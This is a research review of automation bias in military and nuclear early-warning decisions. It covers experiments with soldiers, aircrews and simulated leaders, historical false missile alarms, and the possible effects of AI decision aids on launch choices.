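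A US Army experiment shows the effect of soldiers' experience when they have no aid. In *The Influence of Expertise and Decision Environment on Collective Hypothesis Generation*, Leins, Leonard and colleagues (2018) tested 115 soldiers in groups of three or four. Of these soldiers, 64 had relevant deployment experience. Each group looked at eight scenarios, four about detecting threats and four about unfamiliar medical cases. After the group first assessed the risk, a new piece of information appeared every six seconds until there were four, one of which was much more informative than the rest. The soldiers could stop the scenario when they wanted to change their assessment, ideally when the most informative piece appeared.

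Experienced groups timed their reassessments better than inexperienced groups in the threat scenarios but not in the medical ones. This suggests that they had learned which signs of a threat matter and were not simply better decision-makers. But the researchers didn't assign soldiers to deployments, so other differences between the groups may also have contributed.

Time pressure reduced the share of well-timed reassessments from 45% to 35%, mainly because inexperienced groups reassessed late. Neither experienced nor inexperienced groups rushed their decisions. Under time pressure, experienced groups became more confident and inexperienced groups less confident, but initial threat ratings did not change in either.

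The ability to pick out the most informative sign helps an operator catch a wrong label. However, Leins and colleagues suggest that experienced soldiers stop looking once the evidence passes some threshold. If an aid's label counts towards that threshold, experienced soldiers could stop before they see the evidence that contradicts it. An experiment could test this by repeating the scenarios with a label that is sometimes wrong.

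Kahn and colleagues did not test the effect of training separately from the effect of being a professional, but Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) attributes the West Point cadets' better results to training. Horowitz was more cautious, telling Defense One that the study "suggests" such training could be effective, and that the cadets' training was probably not representative of the wider military.

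### Accountability

Operators who expect to justify their decisions have a reason to check the aid. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students doing a simulated flight task. Students held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were not accountable.

In the 1998 study, by contrast, making airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. But the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and conscientious pilots might both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other. Airline pilots already know they will have to answer for a serious mistake,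 so an experimenter may not be able to make them feel much more accountable.

In the flight task, a student who checked the gauges could nearly always find the right answer, so greater effort should have improved discrimination. When the evidence is ambiguous, accountability might instead encourage operators to choose the decision that is easiest to defend. If superiors are likely to forgive an officer who followed the system but blame one who overruled it, the easiest decision to defend could be accepting the aid's label. Whether accountability reduces automation bias would then depend on what superiors criticise, which these studies did not vary.

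### Two operators with the same aid

Adding a second operator did not reduce errors in a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier, Burdick and Rosenblatt, even though both people would have to overlook the same contradiction. Two-person crews were as likely as individuals to miss events that the aid did not announce (omission errors) and to follow its wrong directives (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

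In a 2001 study of professional aircrews by Mosier, Skitka, Dunbar and McDonnell, the bias persisted in crews, and neither training about it nor display prompts to verify the automation had a measurable effect. The phantom memory of a fire also recurred, although two people had been watching the instruments. In their review, Parasuraman and Manzey go further and state that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is reasonable if "prevent" means eliminate, but results from the Berlin experiments and the student crews show that some kinds of training can reduce particular errors.

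Two operators who use the same aid can make the same mistake for the same reason. Suppose an aid gives 100 wrong labels, and one operator working alone accepts 30 of them. If a second operator is equally good and their misses are unrelated, only 9 wrong labels would get past both. But the evidence against some labels is harder to notice. If each operator overlooks obvious evidence against 50 of the labels 5% of the time, and subtle evidence against the other 50 55% of the time, each still accepts 30 wrong labels, but about 15 get past both.

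Having a partner may also make each operator less careful, as the research on shared responsibility predicts. If each now overlooks 10% of the obvious contradictions and 75% of the subtle ones, about 29 wrong labels get past both, so the second operator has added almost nothing.

A second operator who judges the track without seeing the label cannot be influenced by it. Suppose the second operator misjudges 2% of the tracks with obvious contradictions and 22% of those with subtle ones, and the first operator works as carefully as before.

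| Second operator | Wrong labels that get past both |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| Sees the label and overlooks unrelated evidence | 9 |
| Sees the label and struggles with the same tracks | 15 |
| Sees the label, and both operators check less | 29 |
| Judges the track without seeing the label | 6 |

Even this check is not fully independent, because both operators find the same tracks difficult and may rely on the same radar return. A crew could gain more by giving the second operator a different source of information, such as radio contact with the aircraft.

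The second operator will also disagree with some correct labels. At an error rate of 12%, that would be 108 of the 900 correct labels in the earlier example. The effect depends on how the crew handles disagreements. If a disagreement leads to a further check, two operators can become better at telling right labels from wrong ones. If it blocks an engagement, they will fire on fewer airliners but also on fewer attackers. The further check takes time, and Leins and colleagues had found in an earlier study that working in groups can itself slow decisions. A crew with 20 seconds may have to act before its two members can resolve their disagreement.

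## How far the findings transfer to early-warning crews

An early-warning crew assesses sensor reports of a possible missile attack and tells senior officers how confident it is that the attack is real. None of the experiments described so far tested serving crews, and no other published experiment appears to have done so, although armed forces may have run some in secret. The best available way to judge how far the findings transfer is therefore to compare what crews do with what the participants in experiments did. Most of the public record on crews concerns the United States.

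### What a crew does after an alert

The US system uses satellites, which detect the heat of a missile's exhaust soon after launch, and ground radars, which track the missile itself some minutes later. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, a report to the US Senate, call this combination an important cross-check. A natural event that resembles a rocket in satellite data is unlikely to also produce a missile's track on radar.

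A crew at the satellites' ground station makes the first assessment. According to AU Space Primer's *Missile Warning Systems* (2003), either software or an operator generates the warning message, and the crew evaluates the data before releasing it. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, describes a partly redacted 2011 instruction, which newer rules may have replaced. The instruction divides the work into distinguishing a launch from background such as solar glare, working out whether the missile threatens the United States or its allies, and notifying the command centres.

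The alert also goes to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US and Canadian headquarters. *Defensive Watch* (1985), an Air Force officer's account in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says NORAD's command director immediately contacts the sensor sites. Operators of one type of radar say how confident they are in their report. Staff normally wait for a second source before taking significant action, but may act on strong evidence from one.

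Crews also need to know whether each sensor is working, because a broken radar shows no missiles even when there are some. In the regional warning system that Hayes describes, crews rate their readiness by the worst of three things: the sensor, the processor and the communications. They must immediately report any change in the rating they expect to last more than two minutes.

Command posts then confer by telephone. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference. Duty officers hold a missile display conference to evaluate the data. If NORAD's commander sees a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference brings in the president, and by 1980 nobody had convened one.

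*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) gives an unofficial timeline for a missile launched from Russia. A satellite detects the missile after about a minute, and by the fourth minute crews must report no, medium or high confidence in the threat. Radars detect it between the 10th and 15th minutes. On this timeline, crews must report their confidence before a second kind of sensor can detect the missile. They can compare data from different satellites, but two satellites that both detect heat may make the same mistake.

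### What an alert is worth when attacks are so rare

Suppose a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm for every 10,000 cases without an attack. If one case in a million is an attack, a billion cases would produce 990 true alerts and about 100,000 false ones, so an alert is only about 1% likely to be true. If a crisis raises the rate of attacks to one case in a thousand, the same alert is about 91% likely to be true.

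A crew that reported high confidence would be badly wrong in the first situation and roughly right in the second, even if the screen looked identical. Whether the crew trusts the alert too much therefore depends on the base rate of attacks. No country has ever launched a nuclear missile attack, so nobody can calculate that rate from past cases, and two sensible officers could disagree about it by a factor of a thousand.

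Crews do take context into account. In January 2020, days after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, a crew in Colorado was already watching for an Iranian missile attack when it detected one. "We knew immediately that this was the threat", its mission commander says in C4ISRNET's *How the Space Force foiled an Iranian missile attack* (2021). The crew was right, but the same expectation would have made a false alert more convincing.

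A crisis could also make false alarms more common, because countries may move forces, fire missiles in exercises and run their equipment harder. If the false-alarm rate in the example also rose tenfold, the chance that an alert was true would fall from 91% to about 50%. A crew that allowed for the greater risk of attack but not for the extra false alarms would trust the alert far too much.

A second sensor can help more than any plausible improvement in the first. The table assumes that both are equally accurate.

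| What the crew sees | Attack in one case in a million | Attack in one case in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from one sensor | 1% | 91% |
| Alerts from both, with independent errors | 99% | over 99.99% |
| Alerts from both, where 10% of the first sensor's false alarms also affect the second | 9% | 99% |
| Alerts from both, where they share every error | 1% | 91% |
| Alert from one, while the other works and detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

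If the two sensors' errors were independent, both would give a false alarm together only once in 100 million cases. If a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms also affect the second, this happens about once in 100,000 cases, a thousand times as often, and most of the benefit of a second sensor disappears in peacetime. A shared computer or communications link could easily cause that much overlap.

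The last row shows why crews check sensor health. In a crisis, if a working radar that should see the missiles detects nothing, the estimated chance of an attack falls from 91% to 9%. If the radar is broken, or the missiles haven't yet reached its field of view, the estimate stays at 91%. An operator who mistakes the second situation for the first could dismiss a real attack.

Checking one sensor against another protects crews better against false reports of missiles than against a wrong assessment of real ones. Hart and Goldwater report that in March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and that the predicted danger area for one of them was unusual enough to cause a threat assessment conference. A second sensor's confirmation of these real launches would not have shown where the missiles were going.

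### Rare events in experiments

Threats appear far more often in laboratory experiments than nuclear attacks do in reality. People searching images without an aid miss more targets when targets are rare. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. A warning system that announces launches should reduce this problem, but it also gives crews a reason to stop looking when it is silent. Most of the students whom Bahner and colleagues had only warned about failures overlooked the first unannounced fault, which came after just nine announced ones.

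Manzey and colleagues' 2014 chemical-plant experiments come closest to testing alerts about rare events. In the condition where only 10% of alerts were true, the aid's hit and false-alarm rates imply that about 5% of cases were real faults. Participants ignored fewer alerts when they could check them. If crews do the same, the rarity of attacks should make them look for confirmation instead of obeying the alert.

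Faults that occur in 5% of cases are 50,000 times as common as attacks that occur in one case in a million. At one attack per million cases, a participant would have to judge about ten million cases to see ten attacks, so longer sessions can't close the gap. Researchers could study a single attack after a long quiet period, but each participant would then provide only one useful answer.

### How crews differ from participants

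The table sets out the main differences and what the experiments suggest about each.

| | Most experiments | Warning crews | Likely effect on automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real threats | Common | Frequent missile launches, but no nuclear attacks | Fewer commission errors, more omission errors |
| Feedback | None, or soon after a decision | Often available for launches; attack alerts have all proved false | Fewer commission errors, possible algorithm aversion |
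| Length of service | Minutes or hours | Months or years | Unknown |
| Ability to verify | Varies, often on the same screen | Separate sensors, but radar may come late | Less once radar can see the missile |
| Procedures | Participants choose whether to check | Set checks and conferences | Probably less |
| Teamwork | Usually one person | Several command posts | Less if their data are separate |
| Consequences | Minor | Nuclear war, or an attack without warning | Unclear |

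Crews have much more practice than a reader might infer from the table's first row. Hayes says six to 20 missiles is typical for an uneventful shift at the base in Colorado. In *Seconds Matter*, a Space Force profile of a warning officer, Ayre (2026) reports that more than 150 missiles were fired at Israel within hours in April 2024 and nearly 200 in a second attack that October. The officer says crews train for the most difficult circumstances they could face.

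This practice could increase automation bias. The system is repeatedly right that a missile has been launched, and trust in the Berlin life-support aid rose over a run of correct diagnoses. A crew might extend that trust to alerts that missiles are heading for North America, although the system has no record of correct alerts of that kind.

Experience of false warnings has the opposite effect. Hart and Goldwater count 78 conferences in 1979 about detections that might have threatened North America, and another 69 in the first half of 1980. None involved an attack. Officers who attended many of these would have learned to expect an innocent explanation, which protects against commission errors but could delay their response to a real attack. There were also 3,703 routine conferences over the same 18 months. Frequent small anomalies may keep crews checking, as changes in an aid's accuracy did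 in the 1993 flight simulation, but no experiment shows whether this would last for years.

Set procedures should help because they make checking a required part of the job that a busy operator cannot skip. However, some safeguards do not require operators to check whether an alert is real. Hayes describes a peacetime rule that operators in the regional system must take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. This prevents accidental releases, but an operator who believes a false alert will still press twice. A site commander may also drop the rule in a crisis.

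The regional system deliberately accepts more false reports in return for speed, because short-range missiles arrive quickly. Under the same instruction, failing to report a missile counts as a "mission failure", while a false report requires a cancellation message. Operators therefore have good reason to pass on doubtful alerts, and doing so isn't automation bias if an unnecessary warning does little harm and a missed missile could kill many people. But a control station that serves the regional system also serves the strategic one, where the standard is supposed to be much stricter. Habits could carry over between the two, though no experiment has tested this.

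The studies of two-person crews are a poor guide to teamwork in early-warning crews, because both people used the same aid. Separate command posts with direct links to different sensors are more like two operators with different sources of information. Crew members in the same room are less independent. In a training exercise described in the BBC's *'Sparring in space'*, someone shouts "Launch Yemen!" and the whole crew repeats it. The repetition confirms that everyone has heard, but it also gives them the first person's assessment before they have made their own.

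The experiments on accountability and higher stakes give only weak support for the idea that people take more care when a mistake could start a nuclear war. A warning crew also has no obviously safe default, since reporting "no confidence" during a real attack could leave the country's forces exposed.

Faster software may not leave crews more time to check a warning. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* (Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, 2026) argues that if an AI detected launches sooner, people would have to spend extra time verifying its output, which could use up the time saved. The argument is plausible, but the paper offers no measurements of crews. The argument would be weaker if the AI displayed evidence that a crew could check quickly.

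Testing such a system would also be difficult. To be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below one in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 independent cases with no false alarms. They could only measure its hit rate for a large nuclear attack in simulations, so its confidence estimates might be poorly calibrated for the event that matters most.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

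False alarms in real warning systems offer a rough check on these predictions. On 9 November 1979, data simulating a Soviet attack entered NORAD's live warning system. Wright's *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (2015) stresses that this warning, unlike earlier false ones, looked like an all-out attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the false data appeared simultaneously on screens at the Pentagon and at the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers. Comparing those screens would only have made the attack seem more credible.

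According to Defense Secretary Harold Brown's account, attached to Odom's (1979) White House memo *NORAD False Alarm*, NORAD's staff did not immediately recognise the warning as false and began the procedures for a mass attack. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine missiles on their way, but within about a minute officers noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and showed no launches. They rejected the warning in less than six minutes.

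Other accounts disagree. Air & Space Forces Magazine says officers needed only three minutes, while a National Security Archive summary says NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway". If the summary is right, the staff accepted the false warning for longer than Brown told the president. The technical cause is also uncertain. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure, and he left open whether a person or a computer was to blame.

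On 3 June 1980, a faulty chip inserted the digit 2 into messages that normally reported zero missiles. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of them. According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts rejected the data within minutes for three reasons: the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and different command posts saw different numbers. There had been no such mismatch in 1979, when the same false attack appeared on several screens.

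SAC's duty controller nevertheless ordered bomber crews to start their engines. Hart and Goldwater consider this prudent, and it may have been right even if the controller doubted the warning. If losing the bombers is 1,000 times as bad as starting their engines unnecessarily, the precaution is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above about 0.1%. The calculation changes if the other side might notice the engines and respond. SAC later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should first compare NORAD's data with direct sensor data. The earlier engine starts therefore reflected SAC's rules as well as any individual's trust in the display.

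The fault recurred on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it. SAC's crews started their engines again, but *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (White House, 1980) records that this time officers resolved the alarm without a threat assessment conference. The officers may have learned from the first false alarm or known about the test, so the milder response isn't clear evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

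In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and later said he had expected a real attack to involve many more missiles. His reasoning worked because the false attack was small, and it would have failed during NORAD's 1979 false alarm, when the display showed hundreds of missiles.

These cases show that officers can reject a false attack warning under severe time pressure. In the American cases, they had working sensors that clearly contradicted the display, which the experiments suggest is the most useful kind of evidence. Those cases do not test how officers would respond in the first few minutes of a Russian attack, when the radars could not yet contradict a warning.

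### Why these cases can't provide an error rate

Four dangerous false alarms are too few to show that crews reliably resist them. Even if officers had fully rejected all four, the true acceptance rate could be as high as 53%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Adding the 147 conferences about possible threats in 1979 and 1980 would lower that limit to about 2%, but only if those warnings were as convincing as the four famous ones, and most were probably much easier to dismiss.

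Nobody knows how many false alarms there were. NORAD spokesmen told Senators Hart and Goldwater that computer or communications errors might produce false information two or three times a year, but NORAD had kept no records of such errors before June 1980. GAO, the congressional auditor, reported in 1985 that false events had continued despite repairs. The cases that became public may have been unusually convincing or just unusually disruptive.

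What counts as accepting a false alarm is also unclear. In 1979, NORAD's staff began the procedures for responding to a mass attack, and fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, the latter without the president. The staff accepted the alarm if their first response counts, but rejected it, by Brown's account, if only a final assessment of "attack" counts. To measure automation bias, researchers would also need to know how a similar crew would have judged the raw sensor data without the false display.

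No early-warning crew has faced a real nuclear attack, so a crew that dismissed every warning would have a perfect record. The history therefore can't show whether crews judged well or habitually disbelieved warnings. It also omits the worst possible case, a nuclear war caused by a false alarm, because such a war might leave no one to record it.

The National Security Archive cites Scott Sagan's argument that officers might have reacted more strongly if the false alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious crisis. A test at the same time could have given the satellites a real launch to detect, removing some of the contradiction that showed the display was false. A crisis would have made an attack seem more plausible before anyone looked at a screen.

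Armed forces could learn more by adding false alerts to their regular exercises and giving some crews only the raw sensor data for comparison. They would have to include some exercises with no attack, or crews would learn that every convincing alert was real. But crews usually know when they are in an exercise. In the instruction that Hayes analyses, voice reports begin with the word "exercise", spoken three times, when necessary. Crews expecting a simulated attack may accept an alert that they would doubt on an ordinary night, so even a good exercise would probably reveal more about how crews behave in a crisis than in peacetime.

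## How far the findings transfer to national leaders

A national leader learns of a possible attack later than an early-warning crew does, and from other people. In the United States, where the president alone can order a nuclear strike, crews interpret the sensor data, command posts compare their reports, and advisers turn the result into a short briefing. The president can't inspect the satellite data or see whether a radar is working. The president must also choose a response, which no early-warning crew has to do.

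No published experiment appears to have tested how a serving head of government responds to wrong advice from a decision aid. The available evidence comes from surveys and from people playing the role of a leader.

### What reaches the leader

Jovchevski and colleagues count a decision as automation bias only if the person had evidence against the aid that they could reasonably have recognised. A leader who hears little more than "high confidence of an attack" has no such evidence. If an AI misled the crew, the leader might order a strike on a false warning without showing automation bias, because the bias occurred among the crew. The leader would show it by following the AI after hearing that working radars had detected nothing. Leaders may also know things that crews don't, such as what the other country's government said in a recent phone call.

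A briefing can also make one piece of evidence look like several. If an AI's alert is nine times as likely when there is an attack as when there isn't, and the chance of an attack was one in a thousand beforehand, the alert raises it to about 0.9%. The chance is still about 0.9% if a crew, a general and a security adviser each report an attack because they saw that alert. A leader who treated the three reports as independent would multiply the odds by nine three times and arrive at 42%.

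The wording also loses information, since a leader may not know whether a crew's "high confidence" means 80% or 99%. The odds at 99% are about 25 times the odds at 80%.

### A simulated decision to strike first

Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* reports the experiment closest to a leader's decision. The experiment was part of an undergraduate thesis and has not been peer reviewed. The 113 participants read about five imagined crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators ranging from "no abnormalities" to a sudden near-silence in North Korean communications. Participants had 105 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and to decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned what North Korea had done.

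One group saw only the indicators. The other two also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, though Tao had manipulated the assessments. One of these groups saw assessments that roughly matched the outcome in all four crises, while the other saw an unreasonably high assessment in one low-risk crisis.

In the fifth crisis the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI put the chance of an attack at 67% and recommended a strike. Tao's research summary gives launch rates but not group sizes. The counts in the table are the only ones that fit all three rates and the total of 113, and they also reproduce a p-value that Tao reports.

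| Group | Launched in the fifth crisis | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3 of 34 | 8.8% | 3% to 23% |
| AI with a faultless record | 11 of 35 | 31.4% | 19% to 48% |
| AI that had failed once | 4 of 44 | 9.1% | 4% to 21% |

The AI with a faultless record raised the launch rate by about 23 percentage points (confidence interval 3 to 40). An exact test gives p = 0.03, but p would be 0.06 if one of the 11 participants who launched had held back. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that wrong AI advice can increase launches, but the size of the increase remains very uncertain.

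Tao says that seeing the AI fail "inoculated" participants against automation bias. The data don't support a claim that strong, because an AI that had failed once could have lowered the launch rate by 15 points or raised it by 14, compared with no AI. The AI was also wrong in the only test crisis, so the experiment can't show whether participants who had seen it fail checked its advice more carefully or just doubted it more.

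Some of this behaviour was sensible, because it is reasonable to trust an AI less after it has made a bad mistake in one crisis out of four. But four successes are also weak evidence that an AI is reliable, because an aid that guessed at random between "attack" and "no attack" would get all four right one time in 16.

The time limit also matters, because it allowed only about four seconds per indicator even if participants spent no time on the decision itself. The AI's assessment supposedly came from the same 25 indicators, so it added no independent evidence, but someone who had only skimmed them might reasonably have thought that the AI had read them better. A president who hears a two-minute briefing never gets the chance to read the indicators. In this respect participants were closer to an early-warning crew, and Tao compares their position with Stanislav Petrov's.

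Tao acknowledges that no group in the experiment received advice from a human. A general who announced a 67% chance of attack might have persuaded just as many people, so the result shows that advice labeled as AI had an effect, but not that the label caused it. Tao also presented the crises to two language models, but their choices don't measure human bias.

### Belief and response

Launch decisions depend on what people believe about the threat and how bad they think each mistake would be. Participants in Tao's experiment tended to launch once they put the chance of an attack above about 61%. Under the threshold formula given earlier for acting on an alert, this implies they considered an unnecessary nuclear strike only about 1.6 times as bad as failing to stop a real one.

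The AI's figure of 67% was just above the participants' threshold for launching, so anyone who adopted it would probably have launched. A leader who thought that starting a nuclear war by mistake was nine times as bad as failing to launch during a real attack would need to be 90% sure. That leader could trust the AI as much as the participants did and still not launch. The participants' estimates of the risk are therefore a better guide to automation bias than their decisions to launch. Those estimates were significantly higher in the group whose AI had a faultless record.

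Besides launching or doing nothing, a real leader could, for example, put nuclear forces on alert, which may look like a cautious compromise when the evidence is doubtful. Tao points out that the other side could see an unprovoked alert as preparation for an attack and respond with its own alert, which would then seem to confirm the AI's warning. An experiment that offers only launching or doing nothing would record the leader who raised the alert as having resisted the AI.

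### Presidents in virtual reality

In the Nuclear Biscuit, a simulation by Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt, participants use a virtual-reality headset to play the president of the United States. They learn of incoming missiles and have a few minutes to decide whether to retaliate before the attack destroys the country's land-based missiles. According to Princeton University's Program on Science and Global Security, the researchers collected data in late 2021 from Princeton students and from policy professionals in Washington.

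In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, which introduces an interview with Weiner, Riles reports that two-thirds of participants launched nuclear weapons, even when they had heard that the warning was uncertain or might be false. This figure calls for caution because no journal article with the full results appears to exist, although *Nuclear Biscuit* (Weiner and Kütt, 2025) contains transcripts of what participants did and said. The interview page doesn't give the number of participants or separate the professionals from the students. A Princeton SGS seminar announcement also describes the project as one experiment and two "controlled observations", and an observation has no comparison group.

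The simulation is still useful because it recorded what people did under time pressure. It suggests that telling leaders a warning may be false won't necessarily stop them from acting on it. It doesn't show that participants believed the warning, since someone who thought it only 50% likely to be true might launch for fear of losing the missiles. It also doesn't measure automation bias, because participants had no AI aid. Researchers could measure that by giving everyone the same false warning and telling only some of them that an AI had assessed it.

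The list of options also affects how many people launch. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* describes a survey experiment in which Weiner gave some people only a choice of nuclear strikes and gave others an explicit "don't launch" option too. More people declined to launch when given that option. The additional refusals came mostly from people who would otherwise have chosen the strike with the fewest deaths, which suggests that some of them wanted to refuse but hadn't thought of it.

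*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), a survey of nearly 3,000 people about an imagined ground war with Iran, found a related effect in the American public. Respondents chose between continuing the war, in which between 100 and 40,000 Americans would die, and using a nuclear weapon that would kill 100,000 or two million Iranians, according to NTI's *The Human Biases Behind Nuclear Decisions*. Scientific American, describing what appears to be the same study before publication, reports that support for the smaller strike grew when the larger one was also offered. Marketers call this a decoy effect, in which a bad option makes a similar but less bad one look attractive.

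These surveys involved no AI and no false warnings, but they suggest a danger that experiments on threat labels don't test. An AI could assess an attack correctly and still push a leader towards a nuclear response if it listed three strikes and left out the option of waiting. A leader who picked the mildest strike might feel they had exercised independent judgement. Human advisers can also present such a list, so to attribute the effect to automation, researchers would need a comparison group that received the identical list from a person.

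### What officials and officers say about AI

*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) reports on a workshop that the European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European leaders, held with younger specialists, including former military advisers, behavioural scientists and technology developers. Groups worked through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times. The first round had no disruptive technology, the second added AI-generated misinformation, deepfakes and cyberattacks, and the third kept these and added warnings about points at which bias might affect the decision.

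Pogrebna and Paul say the workshop showed that trust in AI was "highly selective", since people embraced it when it supported their views and dismissed it when it didn't. However, the report gives no rates for either. It mostly describes what participants thought about their own behaviour and how they expected real leaders to behave. Every group also completed the rounds in the same order, so any change in the third round could have come from the warnings or from having already played the crisis twice.

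The idea of selective trust is worth testing because it would make leaders vulnerable in a different way from the students who obeyed a wrong directive. For example, a leader's first judgement might be right 70% of the time and an AI right 85% of the time, with independent errors.

| Out of 1,000 judgements | Leader right | AI right |
|---|---|---|
| They agree (640) | 595 | 595 |
| They disagree (360) | 105 | 255 |

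A leader is right to feel more confident when the AI agrees, since the shared answer here is right 93% of the time. The mistake is to dismiss the AI when it disagrees. A leader who always does so will be right 70% of the time, the same as without the AI, but will feel much surer on most occasions. If the AI relies on the same evidence as the leader's advisers, even agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

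Selective trust seems to contradict Tao's result, in which a third of one group followed an AI that contradicted the indicators. Workshop participants suggested that both can occur because people resist an AI when they already hold a firm view and rely on it when they are unsure. That fits the drone game, in which players mostly gave way to the robot when their own confidence was low. A leader who already expects an attack may therefore accept a false alert too easily, while one who can't imagine an attack may dismiss a real alert.

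*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in a strategic setting. Each officer read nine randomly generated descriptions of an AI-enabled technology that the Army had adopted in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated their trust in each. The descriptions varied in features such as the technology's purpose, precision, independence from human control and expected casualties. Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

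Average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Trust averaged 0.47 at the highest number of civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 over no regulation. These preferences are sensible, and Lushenko argues that they contradict claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

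Ratings of trust can't settle that question. The pilots' questionnaire answers contradicted their response to a false fire message, and an officer could similarly report distrust of autonomous systems in a survey but still follow a wrong assessment in practice. Lushenko's descriptions also covered ground, air and space technology used for purposes such as strikes, intelligence and relaying messages, but none put the officer in the position of a leader receiving advice. Lushenko thinks the same attitudes probably apply at every level of war, but suggests that researchers who doubt this could test strategic decisions directly.

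The table separates what people did in a simulation from what they said.

| Study | Participants | AI gave wrong advice on purpose | What researchers recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao | 113 people, most without relevant expertise | Yes, in one test crisis | Simulated launches and risk estimates |
| Weiner and Kütt | Students and policy professionals | No AI | Simulated launches and interviews |
| *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* | Nearly 3,000 members of the public | No AI | Hypothetical choices |
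| Pogrebna and Paul | Specialists at a workshop | Not as a measured test | Participants' reflections |
| Lushenko | War-college officers | No | Stated trust |

Only Tao's experiment tested automation bias directly, but its participants were the least relevant of any in the experiments that involved AI. Among them, 68% reported no significant relevant expertise. About 7% reported expertise in nuclear security, which would be eight people across all three groups.

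### Whether the public can stand in for leaders

Researchers can rarely recruit leaders, so it matters how closely the public's behaviour resembles theirs. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Joshua Kertzer (2022) compared the effects of 162 experimental treatments on political elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. He also examined 43 years of foreign-policy opinion surveys and found that many differences in attitudes came from the groups' make-up, such as their sex or education, rather than from the elites' expertise.

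Kertzer's comparison is a good reason not to dismiss Tao's experiment merely because most participants were amateurs. If an AI's advice raises the public's estimate of a threat, it will probably raise many officials' estimates too. But the comparison gives more support for applying the direction of an effect to officials than for applying the rates. Tao cites a 2022 study by Smetana to suggest that senior decision-makers may be more reluctant than the public to use nuclear weapons, in which case their launch rate without AI would be well below 8.8%.

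The size of the AI's effect on leaders would then depend on how one extrapolates, and the experiment doesn't show which method is right. If leaders would strike in 1% of such crises without AI, adding Tao's 23 percentage points gives a launch rate of about 24%. The AI also multiplied the participants' odds of launching by 4.7, and applying that ratio instead would raise 1% to only about 5%. Given the uncertainty in Tao's numbers, this second method gives anything from 1.2% to 16%.

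Effects are not always similar across groups, since the West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as young civilians. Most of Kertzer's elites were not heads of government, and the experiments he pooled were about politics, not about using a fallible aid under a deadline. His results help in judging how much the choice of participants matters, but are much less help in judging how reading 25 indicators on a screen differs from hearing a general summarize them.

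Another problem is that even a better sample can't show how a particular leader would act. In Tao's experiment, 11 people with a trusted AI launched and 24 didn't. An average is useful for planning the training of thousands of operators, but in a nuclear crisis one person decides, and that person may act like either group.

### Stakes, stress and advisers

Tao lists reasons why automation bias might be weaker in a real nuclear crisis than in the experiment. People may follow automated aids mainly to save effort, and a leader deciding whether to start a nuclear war would surely make that effort. Leaders may also enjoy hard thinking more than the average participant, or be more sceptical of AI.

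Earlier experiments support only part of this argument. Accountability reduced students' errors in a simulated flight task, but higher stakes did not help people resist wrong advice in *Raising the Stakes*. Extra effort reduces automation bias when people can put it into a useful check, such as reading a gauge. A leader has no gauge, but can ask which sensors detected the missiles, whether the others are working, and whether anyone reached the same conclusion without the AI. Crews could answer these questions quickly. In the first minutes of an attack, though, the answer to the most important one may be that the radars couldn't have seen the missiles yet.

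Other writers expect a crisis to make leaders more dependent on AI. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots and overwhelm them with information. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper, argues that AI support may push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions and making uncertain situations look certain. Both arguments are plausible, but neither rests on an experiment with leaders. The earlier experiments on time pressure give some support to the worry about speed. McGuire and Bernkopf's study of stress gives little support to the idea that fear itself makes people defer.

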